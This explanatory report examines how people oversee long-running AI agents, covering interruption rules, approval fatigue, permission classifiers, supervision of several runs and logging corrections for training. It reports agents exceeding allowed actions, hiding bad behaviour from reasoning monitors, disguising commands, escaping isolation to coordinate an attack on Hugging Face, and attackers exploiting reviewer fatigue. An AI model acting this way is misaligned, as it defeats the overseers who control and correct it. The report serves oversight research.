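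Training can also weaken the link between a model's written reasoning and its behaviour. Baker and colleagues found that penalising a model for suspicious reasoning could leave the bad behaviour in place while making it harder to see in the text. Developers who want to use reasoning for oversight therefore have a reason not to train models on how acceptable it looks. Experts' ratings call for the same caution, because rewarding reassuring explanations could also hide bad behaviour.

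Reviewers often can't see the agent's original reasoning. According to Bolin, the reasoning that Codex carries from step to step is encrypted and comes with a short readable summary. An interface should label that text as a summary, because it may leave out the detail the reviewer is looking for.

An agent's written reasoning can't include a rule the agent no longer has, even if that reasoning is faithful. At step 260 the agent might write "I will use all five years to get more data", and that could be its true reason. The expert would still need the comparison from step 190 to learn why the agent didn't consider the rule about 2025.

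Most of the developers in Dhanorkar's study did not deliberately read their agents' reasoning. One estimated that the agent was wrong about its own reasons 10% of the time, and said it sounded so confident that "you don't get to know". But reviewers who ignore the reasoning altogether miss useful warnings. If an agent writes "I couldn't find the weights, so I'll drop these rows", the expert has a good reason to check the table. The expert still has to count the rows even if the agent writes that "the data are clean".

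## When should an agent interrupt a person?

An agent may write "I couldn't find the weights, so I'll drop these rows" while the expert is in a meeting. The warning helps only if the expert sees it before the report goes out. A request for help can make sure the expert sees it in time, but it interrupts the expert's other work, and people who get too many requests stop reading them.

### Four triggers

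Fixed approval gates stop the agent before every action of a certain kind. Claude Code originally asked by default before every file write and terminal command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Gates are predictable, and the agent can't bypass them by arguing that an action is safe. But commands of the same kind can have very different effects. *SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) points out that a guard may treat writing to a scratch file the same as wiping everyone's home folders. A gate on file deletions would also miss step 32 of the hospital run, where the agent removes rows from a table without deleting a file.

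A second trigger is the size of the possible harm and how hard it would be to undo. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that asking for consent after a payment is made or a message is sent is too late. They examined 63 public papers and documents about agents and found that 40 made clear how the agent's tools worked, but only six made clear where a person could step in. This trigger misses errors that look easy to undo. The deletion of rows at step 32 would seem low-risk because anyone could restore them from the original table, but they would first have to know the rows were missing.

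An agent can also ask when it is uncertain. According to TechRadar, Anthropic found that Claude asked about twice as many questions on highly complex tasks as on simple ones. Developers can train this behaviour. *The Oversight Game* models it as a game in which the agent chooses whether to act or ask, and the person chooses whether to trust or oversee. The researchers trained two language models this way on a tool-use task and report fewer safety violations, though that doesn't show how real people would respond. An agent that asks only when it is uncertain also won't ask about mistakes it makes confidently, such as the deletion at step 32, which looked to the agent like ordinary cleaning.

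The fourth trigger is a separate monitor. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a coordinating program that can start a review when it detects unusual behaviour or rising costs, even if the agent hasn't asked for one. A monitor can catch mistakes the agent is confident about, but only if it has the right information. Claude Code's current monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the commands' output, so it could read a command to drop rows without weights but not a result showing that all those rows came from Hospital C.

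All four could therefore miss step 32 unless someone had added a check on the data, such as "ask if any hospital loses more than a fifth of its rows".

### The interruption rule

The test for when a closer review is worthwhile also applies to interruptions. As before, p is the probability of an error and L is the loss from letting it through. Let c be the chance that the reviewer catches the error, and k the loss from interrupting, which includes the time the reviewer spends reading the request and getting back to other work, and any time the agent spends waiting.

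A request prevents an expected loss of p × L × c, so asking is worthwhile when

p × L × c > k.

Suppose an action has a 5% chance of being wrong, and repairing the damage would take 300 minutes. If the reviewer catches 60% of such errors, asking saves an average of 9 minutes of repair, which justifies a five-minute interruption. If the reviewer catches 10%, asking saves only 1.5 minutes, so the agent should not ask. In that case, the designer should make the request easier to judge or reduce the possible loss, for example by having the harness save a copy before the action.

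This rule treats each request separately, but every request may make the same person less attentive to the next. In an invented example, an agent's errors would cost 100 minutes of repair for each hour of work if nobody checked them. The software asks about the riskiest actions first, so n requests an hour cover 100(1 − e^(−n/10)) minutes of that loss. The reviewer catches a share of 0.9 − 0.01n, and each request costs half a minute. The net value in minutes is

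V(n) = 100(1 − e^(−n/10)) × (0.9 − 0.01n) − 0.5n.

| Requests per hour | Loss covered | Catch rate | Loss prevented | Cost of asking | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63.2 | 80% | 50.6 | 5 | 45.6 |
| 20 | 86.5 | 70% | 60.5 | 10 | 50.5 |
| 40 | 98.2 | 50% | 49.1 | 20 | 29.1 |

A reviewer who gets 40 requests prevents less loss than one who gets 10, even before counting the time spent answering. The extra 30 requests cover another 35 minutes of possible loss, but they make the reviewer worse at judging all 40.

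The best number of requests is about 17. At that point, one more request takes half a minute of the reviewer's time and causes them to miss errors elsewhere, a loss equivalent to about 0.8 minutes. A designer who applied the simple rule to each request and ignored the missed errors would allow about 25.

### A simulated reviewer who gets tired

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this trade-off with 125 coding-agent actions, many chosen because they were hard to judge. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. Fixed rules and a language model scored each action's risk from 0 to 100, and a guard sent every action at or above a threshold to a simulated reviewer.

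The reviewer's reliability after ℓ requests was

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer makes no mistakes up to C requests, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request until it reaches 20%.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
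|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed this fatigue and did not measure it. The formula makes the reviewer worse with every request past a certain point, so asking about everything can easily do more harm than good. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumption. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect and doesn't recover after a break. The study helps show how the trade-off works, but 64% is not a suitable target.

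Turan also had a language model label the actions while playing three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strictly rule-following. Fleiss' kappa for their labels was 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The cautious reviewer called 45 actions safe, and the pragmatic one called 87 safe. Some of this disagreement came from the assigned roles, but real colleagues also differ in how much risk they accept, so a single threshold for interrupting is unlikely to suit everyone.

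An attacker could exploit a reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, with a capacity of 25, a guard that escalated 88% of routine actions let the attack succeed 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A guard that escalated 26% kept the success rate at zero until there were about 100 harmless actions.

### Approval fatigue in Claude Code

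Mitchell and colleagues use "approval fatigue" to describe people approving so many requests that they stop paying close attention. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that this can go on for a long time before a failure reveals it.

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026); the figure in an earlier post was 93%. Most requests concern routine commands, so even a careful person might approve nearly all of them. The company's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence of whether people check requests before approving them. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the request.

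Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Turan only assumed a decline, but Anthropic measured this one. Fatigue may not explain all of it, because Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when each tester saw the command. The low starting rate matters more than the decline. Turan's fresh reviewer catches everything, but these testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session, so asking less often would solve only a small part of the problem.

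Anthropic's automatic classifier, a model that allows or blocks commands, stopped 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers stopped only six that the classifier had allowed, so using both would have raised the share stopped to just 89.6%. But the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also benefits commercially if customers let agents run longer without approval, so an independent replication would be valuable.

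People can also turn off approval requests. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created rules that approve certain terminal commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks disabled. The Decoder reports that even new users automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions. Requesting approval too often can leave no one reviewing the agent's actions, and neither the invented example nor Turan's simulation accounts for this.

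Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of permission requests. The gap suggests that people read the plans, but it doesn't prove that they catch more mistakes in them, because users may reject a plan just because they want a different result. For the hospital run, a question about how to handle missing weights would probably get more thought in the plan than as the thirtieth permission request that morning.

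### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic first limited the damage the agent could do. A sandbox let it work freely in permitted folders and connect only to approved servers, so it had to ask only when it needed something outside those limits. *Beyond permission prompts* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that this reduced permission requests by 84% in the company's internal use. A sandbox lowers L in the interruption rule, so fewer actions justify a request. It wouldn't have prevented step 32, because the agent must be allowed to change the hospital table to do its job.

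In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, which lets the classifier decide on most of the actions that would otherwise need approval. It became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how it works:

1. Tools that only read, and edits to files inside the project, go ahead without a check by the classifier.
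2. For other actions, the classifier makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking.
3. If the quick check flags an action, the classifier reasons about it at more length and makes a final decision.
4. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and calls a person.

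The quick check alone blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real actions by employees' agents. Adding the second stage cut this to 0.4%. At those rates, the 480-step hospital run would have about 41 unnecessary blocks with the quick check alone and two with both stages.

The second stage also let more dangerous actions through. On 52 real cases where an agent went beyond what the user allowed, the share missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

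Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their mode, so their tasks may also have differed. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Auto mode usually calls a person only after it has repeatedly blocked the agent's actions, which saves a lot of attention. But its rules cover damage, data leaks and permission, and a poor scientific choice can pass all of them. The agent would still need to ask the hospital's expert about the analysis itself.

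### Execute, ask or refuse

Some actions might be fine if the user wants them, but a guard that labels actions only as safe or unsafe has no suitable label for them. Safety Sentry, a guard built by Chen, Hu and Wang, can let the agent execute an action, ask the user, or refuse. It refuses actions such as stealing passwords or destroying audit records, even if the user wants them. It asks the user in five situations.

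| Reason to ask | What it could mean in the hospital run |
|---|---|
| A necessary detail is missing | The agent is about to share the report but has no recipient |
| Permission is unclear | An email claims that a manager approved access to more records |
| One action has serious, irreversible effects | The agent is about to send the report to every hospital |
| The target is ambiguous | Two tables have the same name |
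| The agent hasn't checked the current state | The agent assumes that missing weights are spread across all the hospitals |

The researchers ran agents in nine real programs filled with invented data, including a health-records system and a password manager. Two language models labelled each proposed action, and the researchers settled disagreements between the models and checked the whole test set. Including cases from five existing benchmarks, the dataset has 9,203 labelled steps, of which 1,436 were for testing. The guard is a small model with four billion parameters.

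| Guard and test | Correct decisions | Asked when it could have executed | Executed when it should have asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Sentry, main test | 91.0% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, main test | 72.7% | 13.5% | 14.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3, main test | 59.6% | 3.7% | 57.8% |
| Safety Sentry, email service it hadn't trained on | 85.4% | 16.5% | 7.7% |

Safety Sentry probably leads partly because it was trained on the same kind of labels used in the test, and the other models weren't. The share of questions it missed ranged from 5.5% to 14.7%, depending on the agent's model and harness. In a run with 460 steps that need no question, a 5.1% false-alarm rate would produce about 23 unnecessary questions, and the email service's rate would produce 76.

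The operator can adjust how often the guard asks. If it doesn't refuse, it calculates

q = P(execute) / (P(execute) + P(ask)),

and lets the action run when q is at least a threshold τ. If q were an accurate probability that the action is right, the interruption rule would give

τ = 1 − k / (L × c).

If an interruption takes two minutes and the reviewer catches half of all errors, τ is 0.33 when an error loses six minutes and 0.90 when it loses 40 minutes. Chen and colleagues instead chose the threshold with the lowest sum of the two error rates, which treats a needless question and a missed one as equally bad. Their method gave thresholds of 0.78 for the password manager and 0.38 for a ticketing system. A hospital would need to set its threshold from its own losses.

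The guard can also account for a user's stated preferences. In cases where a preference changed the right decision, the guard was correct 87.0% of the time, compared with 56.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. In a separate test, contradictory or outdated preferences lowered its accuracy from 87% to 81%. The paper shows that the guard can predict labels, but it includes no user study to test whether people answer the guard's questions more carefully.

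### A budget for questions

Robotics researchers faced a similar problem before language-model agents became common. A robot that learns by imitation can ask a person to take over when it has difficulty, but constant requests defeat the purpose of having a robot. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021), from the University of California, Berkeley, lets the operator set a budget for these requests. The robot asks for help when a situation is unlike those it learned from or when it seems likely to fail, and the budget determines how unusual or risky the situation must be before the robot asks.

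In the invented example, a designer could start with a budget of 17 requests an hour. A person who supervises several agents needs one budget for all of them, because they use up the same attention. A budget works badly in an hour when a lot goes wrong, so an agent that has run out of questions should postpone any irreversible action it would have asked about and work on something else. Newer systems can also use past corrections to learn when a particular user is likely to step in.

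Interrupting a person is worthwhile only if the answer improves the work. Mozannar and colleagues tested whether such answers help Magentic-UI, using simulated users on 162 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. One simulated user was a more capable language model than the agents, while the other was no more capable but had extra information about the task. They report that human involvement can improve accuracy and bring it closer to human performance.

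Those are two separate reasons to ask. The fact that Hospital C never records weight is extra information that even a more capable agent couldn't work out if nobody had written it down. A simulated user answers immediately and doesn't tire of questions, so the test shows what good answers can add to an agent's work, but not how often a busy expert would provide them.

### What a good request contains

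"Allow this command?" is a hard question to answer well when the command is ten lines of Python. A better request at step 32 would contain the following:

| Part | In the hospital run |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | Remove 11,000 of 40,000 admissions because they have no recorded weight |
| Evidence | Hospital C falls from 11,000 rows to 0, and the other two hospitals keep all of theirs |
| Consequence | The model and the report will no longer cover Hospital C |
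| Options | Keep the rows and leave weight out of the model; remove them and limit the report to two hospitals; give another instruction |
| If nobody answers by 11:00 | Keep all the rows, leave weight out and mark the choice as unreviewed |

The row counts, which the harness takes from the table, should come before the agent's reasons. Anthropic found that its classifier performed worse when it could also read the agent's messages and the output of its tools, perhaps because the agent's description influenced its judgement. The description may influence people in the same way.

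A yes-or-no choice is awkward for an expert who agrees with the goal but not the method. If the expert refuses, the agent may have to guess again, whereas an option such as "keep the rows and leave weight out" specifies what to do next. The expert also needs an open text field, because the agent may not have offered the best option. When the possible loss is large, the interface could hide the agent's preferred option until the expert has chosen. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, deciding first made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions.

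Grouping questions saves time because the expert has to remember what a run is about only once. If remembering takes four minutes and each answer takes one, three separate interruptions take 15 minutes and one group of three takes seven. But if the agent holds a question back too long, it may build hours of work on a wrong assumption. The agent should therefore ask the expert about cleaning the hospital data before it starts fitting models. Groups should also stay small, because people can click through a form of 20 questions as carelessly as through 20 separate requests.

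The end of a stage is a good time to ask, because the agent has finished something the expert can judge and hasn't yet built on it. If the question can wait, it should appear when the expert next opens the interface or finishes another task. Even an irreversible action seldom needs an immediate answer, since the agent can postpone the action. *Agent-Native Applications* describes a review process that pauses only the relevant action, shows the reviewer its context, records the decision and then resumes. This argument for waiting is based on the costs above, not on an experiment with agents.

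Someone also has to decide in advance what the agent should do if nobody answers. When Claude Code runs without an interface and reaches its limit of blocked actions, it ends the run. This is safe, but if the run stops at midnight, no more work gets done that night. If the work is reversible, the agent can take the option that would do the least harm if wrong, save a copy and continue. It should never treat silence as approval for anything it can't undo. If the hospital report is ready while the expert is asleep, the agent should leave it in a drafts folder until morning, with a list of the choices that nobody has reviewed.

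## How can one person supervise several long runs?

An expert who opens the drafts folder in the morning may find work from four agents, each waiting for a different decision. One person can't follow four runs closely at once, but can check each in turn. Robotics researchers studied this problem long before language-model agents existed, and they have a simple way to estimate how many machines one person can supervise.

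### Neglect time and interaction time

Neglect time is how long a run goes well without attention. Interaction time is how long one visit takes, from choosing the run to giving the agent its next instruction. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, use the two to estimate fan-out, the number of robots that one person can operate effectively:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

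If an agent works well for 24 minutes and a visit takes 6, the expert can visit four other agents before the first one needs attention again, so they can supervise five runs. If the expert also spends 4 minutes finding their place at each visit, a visit takes 10 minutes and the number of runs falls to 3.4.

A fourth run would then add little. With three runs, each agent works for 24 of every 34 minutes, so together they do the work of 2.1 agents that never stop. With four, a round of visits takes 40 minutes and the total rises to 2.4. A fifth would add nothing because every agent would wait longer for its turn.

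Experiments with robots show a similar plateau, at a level that depends on the task. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), an earlier study by Olsen and Wood found diminishing returns from adding simulated search robots beyond about eight. *Plan or not* (2014) reports a fan-out of 2.30 for a search-and-rescue robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that couldn't.

Neglect time is hard to measure. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood first gave simulated robots random goals and timed how long each one made progress on its own. These estimates were much too high, because real users redirected robots that were heading for a dead end and gave shorter goals to robots they didn't trust.

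With agents, the mistake can be far larger. The hospital run goes wrong at step 32, about half an hour after it starts, and its neglect time ends there even though the agent keeps working. An expert who counts only the times the run stops would put the neglect time at eight hours, which would suggest a fan-out of 49 with 10-minute visits.

Designers can also raise fan-out without helping anyone. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a robot can go longer without attention if it drives more slowly. More detailed instructions may also lengthen this neglect time, but the time spent writing them counts as interaction.

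### When several runs need help at once

The formula assumes that agents need help one after another. Suppose instead that the gaps between visits and the lengths of visits vary at random, with the same averages of 24 and 10 minutes. In a standard queueing model with three runs, an agent that needs help waits an average of 7 minutes while the expert helps another.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add this waiting time to the formula:

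fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

In the example, the estimate falls again, from 3.4 to 2.4.

Cummings and Mitchell tested the idea with 12 people who each supervised four simulated military drones. The drones followed a planned mission. The operators changed routes when something unexpected happened and, in most versions, gave the orders to arm and fire. The researchers recorded three kinds of delay.

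| What the drone was waiting for | Average |
|---|---|
| The operator to work out and send a solution | 81.5 s |
| The operator to finish with another drone | 35.0 s |
| The operator to notice that it needed attention | 263.7 s |

Problems the operator hadn't noticed accounted for 63% of the waiting time in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones. Including the delays lowered the predicted number of drones per operator by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. The drop was smallest with software that armed and fired automatically unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

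One display warned drone operators about busy periods ahead and suggested schedule changes. During harder sessions, its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected the drones. This shows how advice about the future can distract someone from a present problem, although the comparison between displays is weak because only three people used each version.

A supervisor also needs some idle time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. In the queueing example, three runs would keep the expert busy 73% of the time, and two would keep them busy 54% of the time. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo also found evidence in simulations that operators may be more effective below their maximum capacity. For the hospital expert, two demanding runs may therefore be a better starting point than three.

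### Leaving a run and coming back

The 4 minutes for finding one's place are an assumption, but even a brief interruption can make people lose their place. Erik Altmann and colleagues (2014) had people carry out a fixed sequence of steps. Interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds doubled the rate at which people resumed at the wrong step, and interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds tripled it.

Returning to complex work takes longer. Chris Parnin and Spencer Rugaber (2011) studied 10,000 recorded sessions from 86 programmers. The programmers began editing code within a minute in only about 10% of sessions, and they usually looked around the code first. Neither study involved agents, which may also change files while the person is away.

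Olsen and Goodrich suspect that regaining context limits fan-out more than anything else, however capable the robots are. Cummings and Mitchell couldn't measure the time this takes separately, because they knew when an operator selected a drone but not when the operator understood its situation.

In *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026), 14 experienced users of coding agents described the same difficulty. They most commonly ran three sessions at once. One developer concentrated on one window, then couldn't remember or find what they had asked the agent to do in another. Seven of the 14 kept written logs of decisions and results, which they read when they returned and sometimes gave to the next agent.

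An interface can prepare such a record automatically. It needs to know when the expert last looked at the run, because a summary of the whole run makes them reread what they already know. If the expert last visited the hospital run at step 24 and returns at step 48, the summary might contain this:

| Part | In the hospital run |
|---|---|
| Goal | Predict readmission within 30 days for all three hospitals |
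| Changes since the last visit | The table went from 40,000 rows to 29,000; Hospital C went from 11,000 to 0 |
| Open decisions | Whether to restore Hospital C and leave weight out of the model |
| Assumptions | Patients without a recorded weight resemble the others |
| Next action | The agent will start fitting models; the expert had planned to check the admission dates |

The goal and the row counts should come from the harness, not from the agent's account, and each line needs a link to the underlying step. The last row should include anything the expert intended to do, which can only come from a note they left at their previous visit.

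If this summary cut the time a supervisor needs to find their place from 4 minutes to 1, the basic estimate would rise from 3.4 runs to 4.4. Without the summary, the agent would have to work well for about 10 minutes longer between visits to reach 4.4 runs. Long and colleagues built a similar aid into their tool, which stores raw records, a medium-length history of each session and a short progress summary.

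### Waits that are too short to leave

A return summary helps people who have been away for a while, but many waits last only a minute or two. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people at a large technology company about such waits. Eleven of them used agents several times a day.

The participants couldn't tell how long a wait would last. One said an agent might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". Ten often watched the agent to catch mistakes, but watching felt like wasted time, and most found the trace hard to follow. Eleven switched to other work, and seven mentioned their phones or social media. They often spent longer on these activities than they had planned.

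Users wanted help they could ignore, so Pu and colleagues built Sidecar, a panel beside the agent's chat that can read the conversation, the visible reasoning and the work in progress. One list shows decisions the agent made that the user hadn't specified, such as a formula for the number of dishes at a shared meal. Another suggests ideas to explore, such as tracking allergies. The user can discuss items from either list with a second assistant, which can't change the main agent's work, and nothing reaches the main agent until the user sends it.

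The panel offers more suggestions as a wait gets longer and holds back new ones while the user is typing to the agent. The researchers first had a model predict how long each wait would last, but the predictions were too inaccurate to use.

Sixteen people tried the panel. Half made short videos and half built small web tools. Each person did one task with Sidecar and one without it, working for about 15 minutes on each, and could do whatever they normally did while waiting. The table shows median ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

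| Measure | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time spent in other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Waits in which the person left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| "My attention drifted away from the task" | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Progress on the task while the agent worked | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Involvement in what the AI was doing | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Considered alternatives they would not have thought of | 4.0 | 6.0 |
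| Understood what the AI was doing | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The difference in understanding was small enough to be due to chance, but the other differences in ratings were statistically significant. People stayed with the task and felt more involved, but they also had to do more mental work. Some of that work was useful, since six participants noticed unwanted decisions while the agent was still running, and one of them realised early on that it was building the wrong game.

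Other suggestions were a burden because they came too soon or covered details the person didn't want to decide. One person making a travel video got advice about camera speed before there was a video to judge. Another said that "thinking one step ahead is comfortable", but new suggestions kept arriving while they were still considering the last one. A designer without a coding background wanted to know about fonts and spacing, but she was shown choices about an algorithm that she had deliberately left to the agent.

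The study didn't measure whether Sidecar improved the finished work or helped people catch more errors. Five participants said their interest was partly due to novelty. Many participants paid more attention to the panel than to the code, so a decision missing from the panel might be easier to overlook.

Typical waits in the study lasted about 75 seconds, and each person supervised one agent. A panel that fills every wait would take time an expert needs for other runs. For long runs, it may be better to save the list of unrequested decisions for the return summary and show suggestions only when the expert asks.

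### Choosing which run to visit next

Olsen and Goodrich describe three ways to choose which robot the person attends to next. The system can show each robot in turn, which takes no effort but may leave an urgent problem waiting. The person can choose from an overview of all the robots, which takes longer as their number grows. Or the system can calculate which robot most needs attention and show that one first.

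The queue should rank runs by how much work they lose per minute of waiting, divided by the length of the visit they need, with the highest first. Suppose run A loses 3 minutes' worth of work for every minute it waits and needs a 12-minute visit, while run B loses 2 minutes' worth and needs a 4-minute visit. The expert should visit B first, because A would then lose 12 minutes' worth of work while waiting, whereas B would lose 24 if A went first.

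Ranking runs by a poor measure of urgency can be worse than checking them in turn. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot with a broken wheel that keeps returning to the top of the list because it never makes progress. An agent with an impossible task could do the same, so the expert needs a way to set it aside. Olsen and Goodrich also warn that automatic selection can make it harder for people to regain context if they don't know why the system chose a robot. The queue should show why each item was chosen, such as "waiting 12 minutes for a decision about Hospital C".

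A silent defect doesn't move a run up the queue, so the hospital run could stay at the bottom all day after step 32. Experts should keep some visits for runs that appear to be going well. One visit in five, chosen at random, would be a reasonable start, though nobody has tested that share with agents.

### Quiet displays

The developers interviewed by Long and colleagues improvised overviews with split screens, extra monitors and browser tabs, but still missed agents that had stopped to ask a question. They looked for signs that an agent had finished, asked for clarification, met an error or taken unexpectedly long.

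ParallelPilot, the tool that came out of these interviews, collects the signals in one place. Each task has a card that is blue while the agent works, blinks yellow when the agent needs attention and turns green when the agent reports that it has finished. The yellow card includes the agent's question and a link to its terminal. AgentGUI, described earlier, also has a dashboard for several agents, but ParallelPilot adds a plan that identifies tasks likely to change the same files. One developer found that reconciling overlapping work took longer than doing the tasks one after another.

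Sixteen developers tried matched sets of short coding tasks with and without ParallelPilot. With it, they completed tasks at a 63% higher rate and, at their busiest, supervised an average of one more agent at once. They reported less switching and less effort to keep track, and 14 preferred it to their usual setup. But they reported no significant improvement in their sense of control or their ability to redirect agents. The display helped people keep several agents busy, but this doesn't mean it helped them judge the agents' work.

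A quiet display should change only when the expert may need to act. In the Sidecar study, one participant described the strain of repeatedly checking an agent while doing other work: "your vigilance is everywhere". An interface can show steady colours and a count of open questions at the edge of the screen, and reserve sounds and pop-up windows for cases that meet the rule for interrupting the expert.

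### Sharing people across a fleet

A queue can also serve several supervisors. ThriftyDAgger, the robotics method with a budget for requests, deals with one robot and one person. *Fleet-DAgger* (2022) extends the problem to Interactive Fleet Learning, in which many robots share a smaller group of human supervisors. The system has to decide which robots get a supervisor at each moment, and what one supervisor teaches can improve the whole fleet.

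One correction from an expert could improve several runs. Suppose eight agents are cleaning hospital tables, and an expert corrects one of them for deleting rows with missing weights. The same correction may apply to the others. The interface could find the other runs that deleted rows for the same reason and let the expert check them together, so the expert doesn't have to regain context eight times. It shouldn't apply the correction automatically, because another hospital may have different reasons for missing data.

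Agents are harder to share among supervisors when the work requires special knowledge. Many people can learn to free a stuck robot, but few know how Hospital C keeps its records. Sending a question about those records to whoever is free would shorten the queue but probably produce a worse answer.

### When there is too much to review

Fan-out also assumes that the machines work independently. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity test found a way to exchange messages through shared software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

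The agents produced most of these messages and files in about five days, averaging one every six seconds, day and night. Reading them afterwards at 10 seconds each would take one person 194 hours, or 24 eight-hour days, not counting the roughly 1,300 long transcripts of what the agents did and thought. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI.

The investigators relied on other AI agents to search the material, then checked selected passages by hand. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators didn't notice some errors for a long time and expect that others remain. They also used one of the models involved in the attack, and say they can't rule out that it misled them.

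At this volume, people can review only samples and alerts. Random samples work well for common behaviour. METR found that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents received assignments that traced back to one coordinating agent. The true share was probably between 15% and 50%, so a sample of 30 was enough to show that the coordination was widespread.

Reviewers need much larger samples to find rare events. If one message in a thousand reveals a new kind of attack, a reviewer who reads 500 random messages has a 39% chance of seeing one. For a 95% chance, they would need to read about 3,000, which takes more than eight hours at 10 seconds each. METR found the messages hard to interpret without a lot of context, so the reviewer might still not recognise the attack.

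Alerts can catch rare events sooner if someone has chosen the right signal. A few days before the attack, earlier agents had overloaded the shared software until it failed. OpenAI noticed the outage without having to read any messages, and investigated. An alert that goes off when unexpected traffic between supposedly isolated agents passes a set limit could give a similar warning before anything breaks.

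The agents must not be able to change the records behind these alerts. METR estimates that an agent disguised a command it ran in about 7% of the transcripts, although the cases it found were small tests that were easy to spot. Reviewers can compare the transcripts, including those of agents that triggered no alerts, with network logs and file changes recorded where the agents can't alter them.

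## How does an expert's feedback become training data?

Logs that agents can't alter are useful for training the next model as well as for checking the current one. A successful run's log is simple to turn into training data. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Lù and Reddy (2026) had a large model carry out web tasks and kept the 2,322 runs that passed an automatic check. They split these runs into 16,353 examples, one per step. Each input held the goal and the current page, and each target was the large model's reasoning and next action. Training on these examples raised a smaller model's success rate on a web benchmark from 31.0% to 41.5%.

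An expert's correction takes more work to convert into training data. It concerns an earlier action, which the expert may not have identified. The software has to match the correction with what the agent saw before that action and with a better action the agent could have taken.

### One logged correction

Suppose the expert returns to the hospital run at step 48, sees that Hospital C has no rows left, and traces the loss to step 32. They restore the checkpoint from before that step and tell the agent what to do instead. A useful log entry would contain the following:

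| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Predict readmission within 30 days for all three hospitals |
| Context before the step | The agent's exact input at step 32, including the notes on weight that it opened at step 12 |
| Environment before the step | A checkpoint of the table with 40,000 rows |
| Rejected action | Delete every row without a weight |
| Correction | Count the missing weights for each hospital, then keep all rows and leave weight out of the model |
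| Reason | "Hospital C does not record weight, so this removes all of its patients" |
| Kind of problem | A mistake, not a personal preference |
| When the expert stepped in | Step 48, after reading the return summary and opening steps 30 to 33 |
| Outcome | Original branch: 29,000 rows, none from Hospital C. New branch: 40,000 rows, 11,000 from Hospital C |

This entry can produce four kinds of training example. An imitation example pairs the context with the correction, and training makes the correction more likely by lowering

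−log π(a⁺ | C),

where C is the context, a⁺ is the corrected action and π(a | C) is the probability that the model gives to action a.

A preference pair adds the rejected action, a⁻. A common training method, direct preference optimisation, lowers

−log σ(β [log(π(a⁺ | C) / π₀(a⁺ | C)) − log(π(a⁻ | C) / π₀(a⁻ | C))]),

where π₀ is the model before this training, β controls how strongly training holds the model near that starting point, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The value falls as the correction becomes more likely relative to the deletion. Both actions must be possible answers to the same context, which is why the log needs the exact input at step 32.

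A step-level reward gives one action a score, such as −1 for the deletion. With a critique, the expert's reason is the training target, so the model learns to explain what is wrong with an action before it learns to replace it.

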